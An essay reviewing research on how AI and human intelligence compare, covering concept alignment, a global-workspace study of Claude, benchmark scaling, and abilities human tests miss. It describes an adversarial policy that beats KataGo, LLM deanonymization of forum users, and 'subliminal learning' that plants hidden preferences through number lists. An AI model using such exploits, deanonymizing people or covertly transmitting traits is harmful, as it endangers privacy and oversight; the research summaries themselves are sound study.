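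Researchers have partly closed one gap between how people and vision models group things in pictures. People group things at several levels at once, so a beagle is both a dog and an animal. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) reports that vision models don't capture all of these levels. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences explains in *When AI “thinks” like us* that the models have trouble with things that are related in meaning but look different, such as a parrot and a whale.

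Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgements of similarity, then used it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely, which counts against calling this difference fundamental. They also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which suggests that the human way of grouping things is not just a quirk of our species.

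### A workspace in a language model

We are unaware of most of what our brains do. You can say what you plan to cook tonight, but not how you keep your balance. According to global workspace theory, an influential but disputed account in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared "workspace" that all of them can use.

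In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models by searching for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its state *h* would alter the final state *h*_final, from which the model picks its next word. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get *J* = E[∂*h*_final/∂*h*]. They then used *J* to translate any state *h* into a short list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

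In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lists from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these states play the role that the theory gives conscious contents in people. They report that a model can describe the states, call them up on request, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and that only a small part of its processing takes this form. When they suppressed the states, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the network directly. If Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers outside the workspace, that would also help explain why it couldn't report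 how it did so.

The researchers also report what they call structural signatures of a workspace. The states carry clear content only in a middle band of layers, few are active at once, and they connect to more parts of the network than ordinary states do. I give this last signature less weight because the method selects states for their average effect on later output across many texts, and such states are likely to have wide connections.

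These signatures don't establish that the model has the architecture the theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a language model has no obviously separate processors. Information circulates in loops in the brain's workspace, while in the model it passes through the layers once for each word. It is also unclear whether the model's states compete for a place as sharply as the brain's do. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside comment, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they say that the company's report changed partly in response to their questions.

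### Where the likeness comes from

These similarities have two main explanations, and both could be true. One is that models resemble people because they learned from what people wrote. The other is that people and models learn about the same world, and there may be only a few good ways to represent it.

If AI systems resemble us because they learn from human data, a system trained mostly by trial and error, with few human examples, should resemble us little and be especially unlikely to make our characteristic mistakes. If the resemblance comes from learning about the same world, that system should still distinguish dogs from furniture, and do so more clearly as it improves. Neither explanation predicts that it would forget the eighth digit in a list. That limit probably comes from how brains work, so learning from our text or our world wouldn't necessarily reproduce it.

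The shared weakness in logic is less convincing evidence of copying than it first appears. Conclusions that sound believable are true more often than ones that don't, so a system that learned about the world without our help might also rely on believability.

Huh and colleagues' comparisons are more useful here. Some of their vision models had learned from photographs without captions, and still agreed to some extent with language models. This supports the shared-world explanation, although people chose what to photograph. Vision models that had also learned from captions agreed with language models more, as the human-data explanation predicts.

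Games provide the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI systems develop human concepts without copying them. Researchers found that AlphaZero's network represented many concepts that human chess players use, along with some that players lacked. Copying can't explain the overlap, because AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. But chess is very limited and is identical for the program and the player, so the two should arrive at the same concepts more easily there than almost anywhere else. Language models are a poor test because their trial-and-error training begins only after they have learned from trillions of words of text.

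## Can people and machines be ranked on one scale?

An AI system can share many concepts with people and still have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses. Much writing about the future of AI overlooks this because it ranks every mind, human or artificial, on a single scale of intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the lower part of that line in 2005. He used "narrow AI" to mean AI that does one useful job that once required human intelligence, and does it at least as well as people do. On this view, a chess program ranks below us even though it beats us at chess, because it can do nothing else. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to broaden steadily until it had a human range of abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the line upwards. He put the AI of the time far below the "human baseline" and imagined a machine that reaches that baseline,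 later equals all of humanity combined, and eventually far exceeds it. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest".

Anyone who plots AI's rising intelligence, or predicts the year it will reach human level, needs a single scale for both people and machines.

### The case against a single line

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists. They first argue that the "human level" on it shifts, because people stop counting a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it, as happened with chess. The term is also vague. To give a system an overall level, someone would have to list every kind of mental task, decide how much each one counts and combine the scores. One formula might give a level of 3.56, while another that is equally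 reasonable might give a very different number.

They also see no good reason to choose our species as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling. A standard built around people gives most weight to what people happen to do well. People learn language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, hold little in working memory, and read and calculate slowly.

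These objections would matter less if a single measurable ability lay behind performance on every kind of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Recognizing the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this skill and verbal puzzle-solving are parts of a single ability. They prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and to call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Some researchers have tried to average over all possible environments with a formal measure, but on this view any way of weighting the environments is arbitrary.

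For their view of human intelligence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have a variety of specific abilities rather than one all-purpose ability. This is the weakest part of their case. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) summarizes evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, because even if people who solve IQ puzzles well tend to have wider abilities, a machine that solves them may not.

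The charge of vagueness has limits too. If a system does better than people at every task, it ranks higher under any rule that rewards higher scores, however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to describing such a system. The charge is therefore strongest in the middle of the scale, where current AI systems are, because people and machines are each better at some tasks there.

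The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such mixtures "savant systems". They are broader than a chess program, exceed people in at least one ability and fall short in others. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", which would behave just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. To become strict AGI, today's chatbots would have to get better at some things and worse at others. AI might therefore never pass through a humanlike stage, and someone waiting for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could be caught off guard.

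Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this by distinguishing "familiar" from "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it works as we do. Both are matters of degree. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger than either. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 would count as outwardly familiar, since it gives the usual answer, but inwardly strange.

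They conclude that an absurd mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Optical illusions fool people, but nobody takes this as proof that people are stupid. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has a broadly human set of abilities. Sceptics who point to the mistake and enthusiasts who point to the score both judge overall intelligence by a single task. A long run of related mistakes, however, would be evidence of a real gap.

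### One set of scores, two rankings

A small made-up example shows how much depends on the formula. A person and a machine take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 55.5 |

The machine ranks ahead of the person by the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root. The machine's is ∛(95 × 90 × 20), or about 55.5, which puts the person ahead.

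The arithmetic mean counts a point the same on every test, so the machine's leads of 35 and 30 points outweigh its deficit of 40. With the geometric mean, equal ratios cancel out, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. The machine scores 1.58 times as much as the person on test A and 1.5 times as much on B, but only a third as much on C. Multiplying these ratios gives about 0.79, which is less than 1, so the machine has the lower geometric mean.

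The better rule depends on how someone will use the machine. If an office can give it tasks like A and B and leave C to a colleague, the score of 20 matters little, and the arithmetic mean describes the machine's usefulness there fairly well. If every job needs all three abilities, the weak one limits the value of the others, and the geometric mean is more accurate.

The person can come out ahead even on the arithmetic mean. The machine falls behind if test C counts for more than about 45% of the total. It also falls behind if the examiner splits C into two tests and the machine scores 20 on each, because its average drops to 56.3 even though the machine hasn't changed. Anyone who puts together a set of benchmarks makes similar choices when deciding how many should be about mathematics and how many about reading clocks.

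*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a score can rank systems correctly even if its points don't mark equal steps in ability. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires equal steps, and so does averaging scores across tests, because an average lets a gain on one test offset a loss on another. The essay adds that tests of people have the same problem.

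### How uneven are today's systems?

This matters because real systems have uneven abilities, which Karpathy named "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in The Indian Express). In people, by contrast, he described knowledge and problem-solving abilities as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood.

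In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" on a first try, and only five answered "drive" ten times out of ten. The test comes from Opper, a company that sells access to models, but unlike most such stories, it includes a human comparison. A polling firm put the same question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose to drive, so the question is less trivial for people than the jokes about it suggested.

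A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. It might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it generally picks the more cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden condition and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 got almost every question right when the condition applied, but after the researchers removed the condition, it still answered as if the condition applied in 18% of trials. Human raters did this 10% of the time. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as the raters did, though the comparison favours the raters because their answers helped select the questions.

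Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose probabilities they could read directly. The preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a real option. The need to bring the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. In the six models that got the original question wrong, the answer did not change to "drive" until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car should have decided the answer, but the models only weighed it against the short distance.

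This type of mistake was still common in the summer of 2026. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept questions that had made a strong model fail. When asked about the same facts without the misleading task, models often answered correctly. Their difficulty therefore lies largely in applying knowledge, and Wu and colleagues found that better prompts removed much of it. Li and colleagues are more doubtful about such fixes, since only one of their twelve preplanned prompting comparisons showed an improvement in models' ability to tell the paired questions apart. Both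 studies came out before the newest models of autumn 2026.

Systems that are far better than any person can have weak spots too. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than the best professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. The second program won 973 of 1,000 games, although KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move. It lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

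KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games against a new version that barely searched, and none of 400 against one that searched more. But the researchers trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. After more repairs, another attacker won 56% against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The repairs made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness, and people could still easily play the positions correctly.

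A single rating scale doesn't fit these results, even within Go. Pelrine beat KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and top professionals would beat Pelrine. Ratings still predict ordinary games well, but they fail when an opponent looks for a weakness to exploit.

### Models' scores rise and fall together

Despite jaggedness, a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on almost any test, so rankings agree more when the models span many years than when they span one.

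Epoch uses this agreement to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)),

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α_*b* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. If it is one unit higher and the slope is 1, the model should score 73%.

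A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a specialised model may get a low number despite being very capable in its own field.

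Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but they chose it for simplicity. It works fairly well, with the formula accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

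Strong correlations between scores also weaken Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that the weights are arbitrary, at least for comparisons between models. If most scores rise together, changing the weights has little effect on the ranking. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index, which uses a different mix of tests. The two indexes disagreed far less than the objection would lead us to expect.

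Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what the single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness".

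Other studies mostly find a strong general factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks test the same thing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac put the figure at 65.6% and found a second, narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, but finds extra links between tests with similar content, such as two that contain mathematics. However, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such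 conflicts to differences in the tests and models each study included.

The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the later group contains only four models, and with so few, the first component would explain a large share of the variation even if the scores were random.

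### Is it the same factor as in people?

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. It doesn't show what causes the differences, and it applies only to the group that took the tests. Scores might rise together among models for different reasons than they do among people. Krakauer lists several: developers build each model to improve on the last one, train their models on much of the same text, and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks.

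Because laptop screens, batteries and processors all improved between 2005 and 2025, a laptop with a sharper screen usually had a faster processor. Manufacturers improved each part separately because buyers wanted all of them, so the correlation doesn't mean that one hidden quality drives both. Epoch AI calls the equivalent possibility for AI the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

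Even a perfect general factor among models wouldn't put people on the same scale. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a law exam and 10, 20 and 30 on reading clocks. Their scores are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to determine both of a model's scores. A person who scores 50 on law and 90 on clocks doesn't fit on that scale, because her law score matches the weakest model's while her clock score is far above the strongest model's. The correlations among models are good evidence that we can rank models, but they don't show whether we can rank people against them.

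### Will the gaps close before they matter?

Defenders of a single scale can reply that the unevenness is temporary. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A commenter later gave the same task to OpenAI's o3 and reported that it got the length right. Another commenter accepted that AI's abilities are "spiky" but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a graph covering a long period, such a short transition would look like a single crossing, and one line would describe AI's progress reasonably well.

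Some recent gaps have closed about that fast. In March 2026 François Chollet's ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that untrained people can solve without instructions, and the leading models scored less than 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard test conditions. Other gaps are closing more slowly. Stanford HAI reports that the best model scores 50.1% at reading clocks, still far below the human score. The weakness in KataGo remained after more than a year of deliberate attempts to fix it.

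The reply also depends on what the scale is for. Five uneven years hardly show on a graph that covers a century, but they are what matters to an employer deciding this year which tasks to give a machine. A model's average score is a poor guide to whether it will take into account that the car is still at home.

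## Which AI abilities do human-based tests leave out?

A test built on human abilities can show when a model is bad at everyday tasks such as reading clocks or planning errands. Abilities that people lack are easier to overlook. Critics say human-based tests miss many of these, but whether the critics are right depends on the kind of ability.

Many of AI's best-known feats are human tasks done better. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives the extreme example of a cheap smartphone's processor, which can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. The phone and a careful child would both get full marks on an arithmetic exam, so the exam would not show how large the difference is.

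Human-based tests also leave out things people can't do or have never seriously tried, such as naming the author of an unsigned paragraph by a stranger. No school or profession sets an exam in this. Other abilities come from being software. A company can run ten thousand copies of a model at once, which an exam for a single candidate doesn't measure.

The only abilities that human-based tests miss by design are the untried abilities and the software abilities. The tests miss them because they borrow their tasks from human life, not because they compare AI scores with people's. Once someone has thought of an unusual task, they can give it to people too, and a human baseline often shows that the ability is unusual.

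### Guessing who wrote a text

In 2024 some researchers argued that the usual tests missed a family of abilities, and they began with anecdotes. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had reportedly used GPT-4's base model as a writing assistant. A base model has had only the first stage of training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The character it was playing kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. In another story, a programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link, containing her name, to her collection of drafts.

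The researchers thought that ordinary testing would miss this ability for two reasons. Developers train chat models not to make bold guesses, so a chat model may decline to name an author even if it could. Most tests also set a specific task, while these guesses appeared when the model was free to continue a text in any direction. The researchers concluded that forecasters need to watch models in open-ended use, because future models may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

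Such stories are weak evidence by themselves because people retell the surprising successes and forget the wrong guesses. A well-known writer like Drexler is also an easy case, since so much of his work is online. To address part of the problem with chat models, *Truesight*, a proposal for studying this ability, suggests making the model choose from a fixed list of answers or reading off the probability it gives each one.

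A controlled study of a closely related ability had already appeared in October 2023. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could work out eight facts about people, including their age, income and location, from their Reddit comments. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

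The test covered 520 people, and GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. The researchers used the ordinary chat version, which never refused to answer. After they used commercial software to remove every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, so it was also using less direct clues.

This study could not have shown an ability far beyond ours, because people wrote the answer key. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and counted a model's answer as right if it matched their own, so GPT-4 could get no credit for noticing something they had all missed. The comparison also favoured people by letting them search the web and see which forum each comment came from. In 51 cases they needed the forum's name to find the answer, and GPT-4 got many of these right from the comments alone.

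Later studies avoid the problem by using people whose identities are known. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the profiles to an AI system that could search the web. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had not tried to hide who they were, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

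The same system named 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so they are less certain of this number. They note that the system relied on clues a skilled investigator would recognise. The main change is that work that took an expert hours now takes minutes. On this evidence, identifying people online is closer to a human task done faster than to a new kind of perception.

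Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, report a larger gap between models and people. They gave the model Qwen2.5-72B the title and summary of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, an author of the paper and four others who worked on similar topics. The model ranked the author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, did so 11% of the time.

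Random guessing would have scored 20%, compared with the graduate researchers' 11%. The researchers also put the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice as often as expected by chance, so something seems to have steered them towards the wrong names. It is therefore safer to compare the model's 42% with chance than with the researchers' score.

The model saw only the candidates' names, so it must have learned something in training about what they work on. When the other four names came from unrelated fields, its score rose to 69%. Gloire and Mitra accept that senior scholars who know a field well might do better than the graduate researchers in their study. An experienced reviewer who recognises a problem that a rival often works on is using much the same information as the model.

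A speaker's voice can also reveal personal characteristics. In *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), 50 people tried to infer these characteristics from recordings. The best AI system was 22.5 percentage points more accurate on average, but the comparison used only three speakers, too few to show how general the advantage is.

### Predicting the next word

Next-token prediction is an obvious place to look for an ability that exams leave out, because language models practise it in training and people never practise it as a separate skill. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had sixty people play a game in which they guessed each token of passages from the web before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand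 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant.

Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. But part of the gap may come from the odd way models split words into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, people came much closer to the models.

Scoring only a model's best guess also gives an incomplete measure, because the model gives a probability to every possible token. Perplexity is the usual measure of how good these probabilities are. It equals 2^*L*, where *L* is the average of −log₂ *p* and *p* is the probability given to the token that came next. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

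Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers therefore showed people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the right one. If *r*(*x*) is how many times as likely a person finds token *x* as the correct token *y*, the person's probability for *y* is

*p*(*y*) = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all tokens, including *y* itself. Suppose there were only three tokens, and someone thought that one wrong token was twice as likely as the right one and the other was equally likely. The sum would be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the person's probability for the right token would be one quarter. To avoid asking about all 50,000, the researchers used a small language model to pick plausible candidates and estimated the rest of the sum from those.

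People did worse than small language models on this measure too. The method assumes that all 54 participants had the same expectations and bet in the way that would earn them the most points, which the researchers themselves call questionable. Still, the method improved on an earlier claim that people had a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. That figure for people came from extending a curve far beyond the data and had made people look better than the models.

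It is less clear what the models are better at. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that their advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge, and that a system can predict words well and still plan badly. A shorter account of the experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, suggests that a few more hours of practice might let people beat the small models of 2017, though not modern ones. Nobody has spent years training a person to predict the next token, as we do with musicians, so we don't know how good people could become.

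### What doctors had not seen in the pictures

Networks can also detect things in medical images that even highly trained people miss. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could usually tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye specialists did not know how to do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that could tell patients' self-reported race from images such as chest X-rays, in which radiologists knew of no obvious sign of race.

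Later work made the finding about race less mysterious. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted patients' age and sex well, including in videos from another hospital. This is not very surprising, since hearts change with age and differ between men and women in ways that doctors already measure, though doctors don't normally use ultrasound to estimate age.

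The networks predicted race less accurately, and their accuracy did not carry over well to the other hospital. The study attributes the success they did have to confounders, which are other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups among the patients. For example, if one group of patients is older on average, a network that can estimate age can guess race better than chance without detecting race itself.

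This shows that a network doesn't need to have found a new fact about the body to do something no specialist does, though it doesn't settle how networks read race from X-rays, which are very different images. The ability still matters in a hospital, because a program that can infer race might treat patients differently based on race, and a doctor looking at the same image would not notice.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

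Researchers can use the chess program AlphaZero to study whether people could learn what a machine has found. Researchers had earlier searched its network for concepts that players already use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same kind of network for ideas that people did not already have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

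They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers without deciding in advance what the patterns should mean. They kept only those that were new and teachable, and found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four improved and describes the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

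Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with unusual positions. The method also discards any concept that seems impossible to teach. It can therefore show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not that they can learn all of it.

Chess ratings had shown for years that programs play better than people, but not whether a program wins by calculating further ahead or by using ideas that human players lack. The researchers had to look inside the network to find out.

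### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which has no clear human equivalent. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, for example by telling it that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal more often.

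van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other models and other preferences. To check that the numbers themselves carried the preference, they trained a second student on lists from a teacher without one. In their most striking case, a student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the second student.

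But the effect was uneven. Students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Lists of chess moves worked less well than numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect. For Qwen, a simple statistical test barely distinguished the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting as identical networks. Giving the teacher a preference shifts its settings slightly in some direction. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, its settings tend to shift in a similar direction, and it picks up the preference too.

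Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general this effect is. LoRA saves compute by freezing the network and training only a small add-on. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with opening instructions that differed from those in its training. They conclude that the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

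*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) contradicts part of this. The researchers passed on preferences while training whole networks without LoRA. They also passed them between models with different starting points, training texts and designs, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their typical increase was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

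Tang and colleagues also found that, in at least some models, slight differences in how often each number appears carry much of the preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals, but in no meaningful order. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models.

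Subliminal learning hardly counts as an ability, because the student model doesn't solve a problem and nothing suggests that the teacher model means to pass anything on. But it could matter to developers, who often train new models on the output of older ones. Reading the training data would not reveal the student's new preference, because the data contains only numbers, and neither would an exam on the subject of the training.

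### What software can do because it is software

Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it is cheap. All the copies share the same weights, the numerical settings that hold what the network has learned, so each copy starts with all of the model's skills. Developers can pass an improvement to every copy by sending out a new file of weights, whereas a surgeon's colleagues each have to learn her new technique for themselves.

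Running copies of a model do not automatically share their experiences, though, any more than human colleagues do. Each works on its own text, and what it reads affects the others only if it sends them a message or the developers use the text for further training.

Copies are useful even when they don't communicate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, and a proof checker can recognise a correct answer. If *n* copies try independently, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

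1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A system that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts. On an exam that allows one attempt, the same system would fail 19 times out of 20.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model often aren't. If they all fail because the network lacks knowledge it needs, more copies won't help. The weakness that let an amateur beat KataGo at Go was present in every copy of that version. Sixty people with different educations are less likely to all have the same gap in their knowledge.

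Most exam results also leave out speed. Staab and colleagues estimate that their models were about 240 times as fast as people at inferring personal facts, at a hundredth of the cost. At that rate, the profiles that took people 112 hours would take the models about half an hour. But the advantage varies enormously between tasks. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that a phone can do a lifetime of human multiplication in a second, while even the best chess programs cannot do a champion's lifetime of work that quickly.

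Finally, copies can work together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated during a test of something else. People also coordinate in large numbers, and a fair comparison for a thousand agents would be a company with a thousand employees. But someone can start the agents within minutes, without recruiting or training them. A test that compares one model with one person doesn't measure how well a group of agents coordinates or how quickly it can be assembled.

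### Accidents, tests and practice

Researchers found several of AI's unusual abilities by looking for them. Shlegeris and colleagues set out to measure next-word prediction, and Schut and colleagues searched for unknown chess concepts. Staab and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, a kind of test that supposedly hides such abilities, and found that an ordinary chat model could infer personal facts. People did discover some abilities by accident, as with the coordinating agents and the stories about GPT-4 recognising writers. But if human-based tests hid most of AI's unusual abilities, we might expect most discoveries to be accidental.

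This record is biased, however, because it leaves out any ability that nobody has tested or stumbled on, so we can't infer from it how many remain. It does show that deliberate tests can find unusual abilities when researchers choose tasks based on how the system was trained or what is inside it, rather than on what people are good at.

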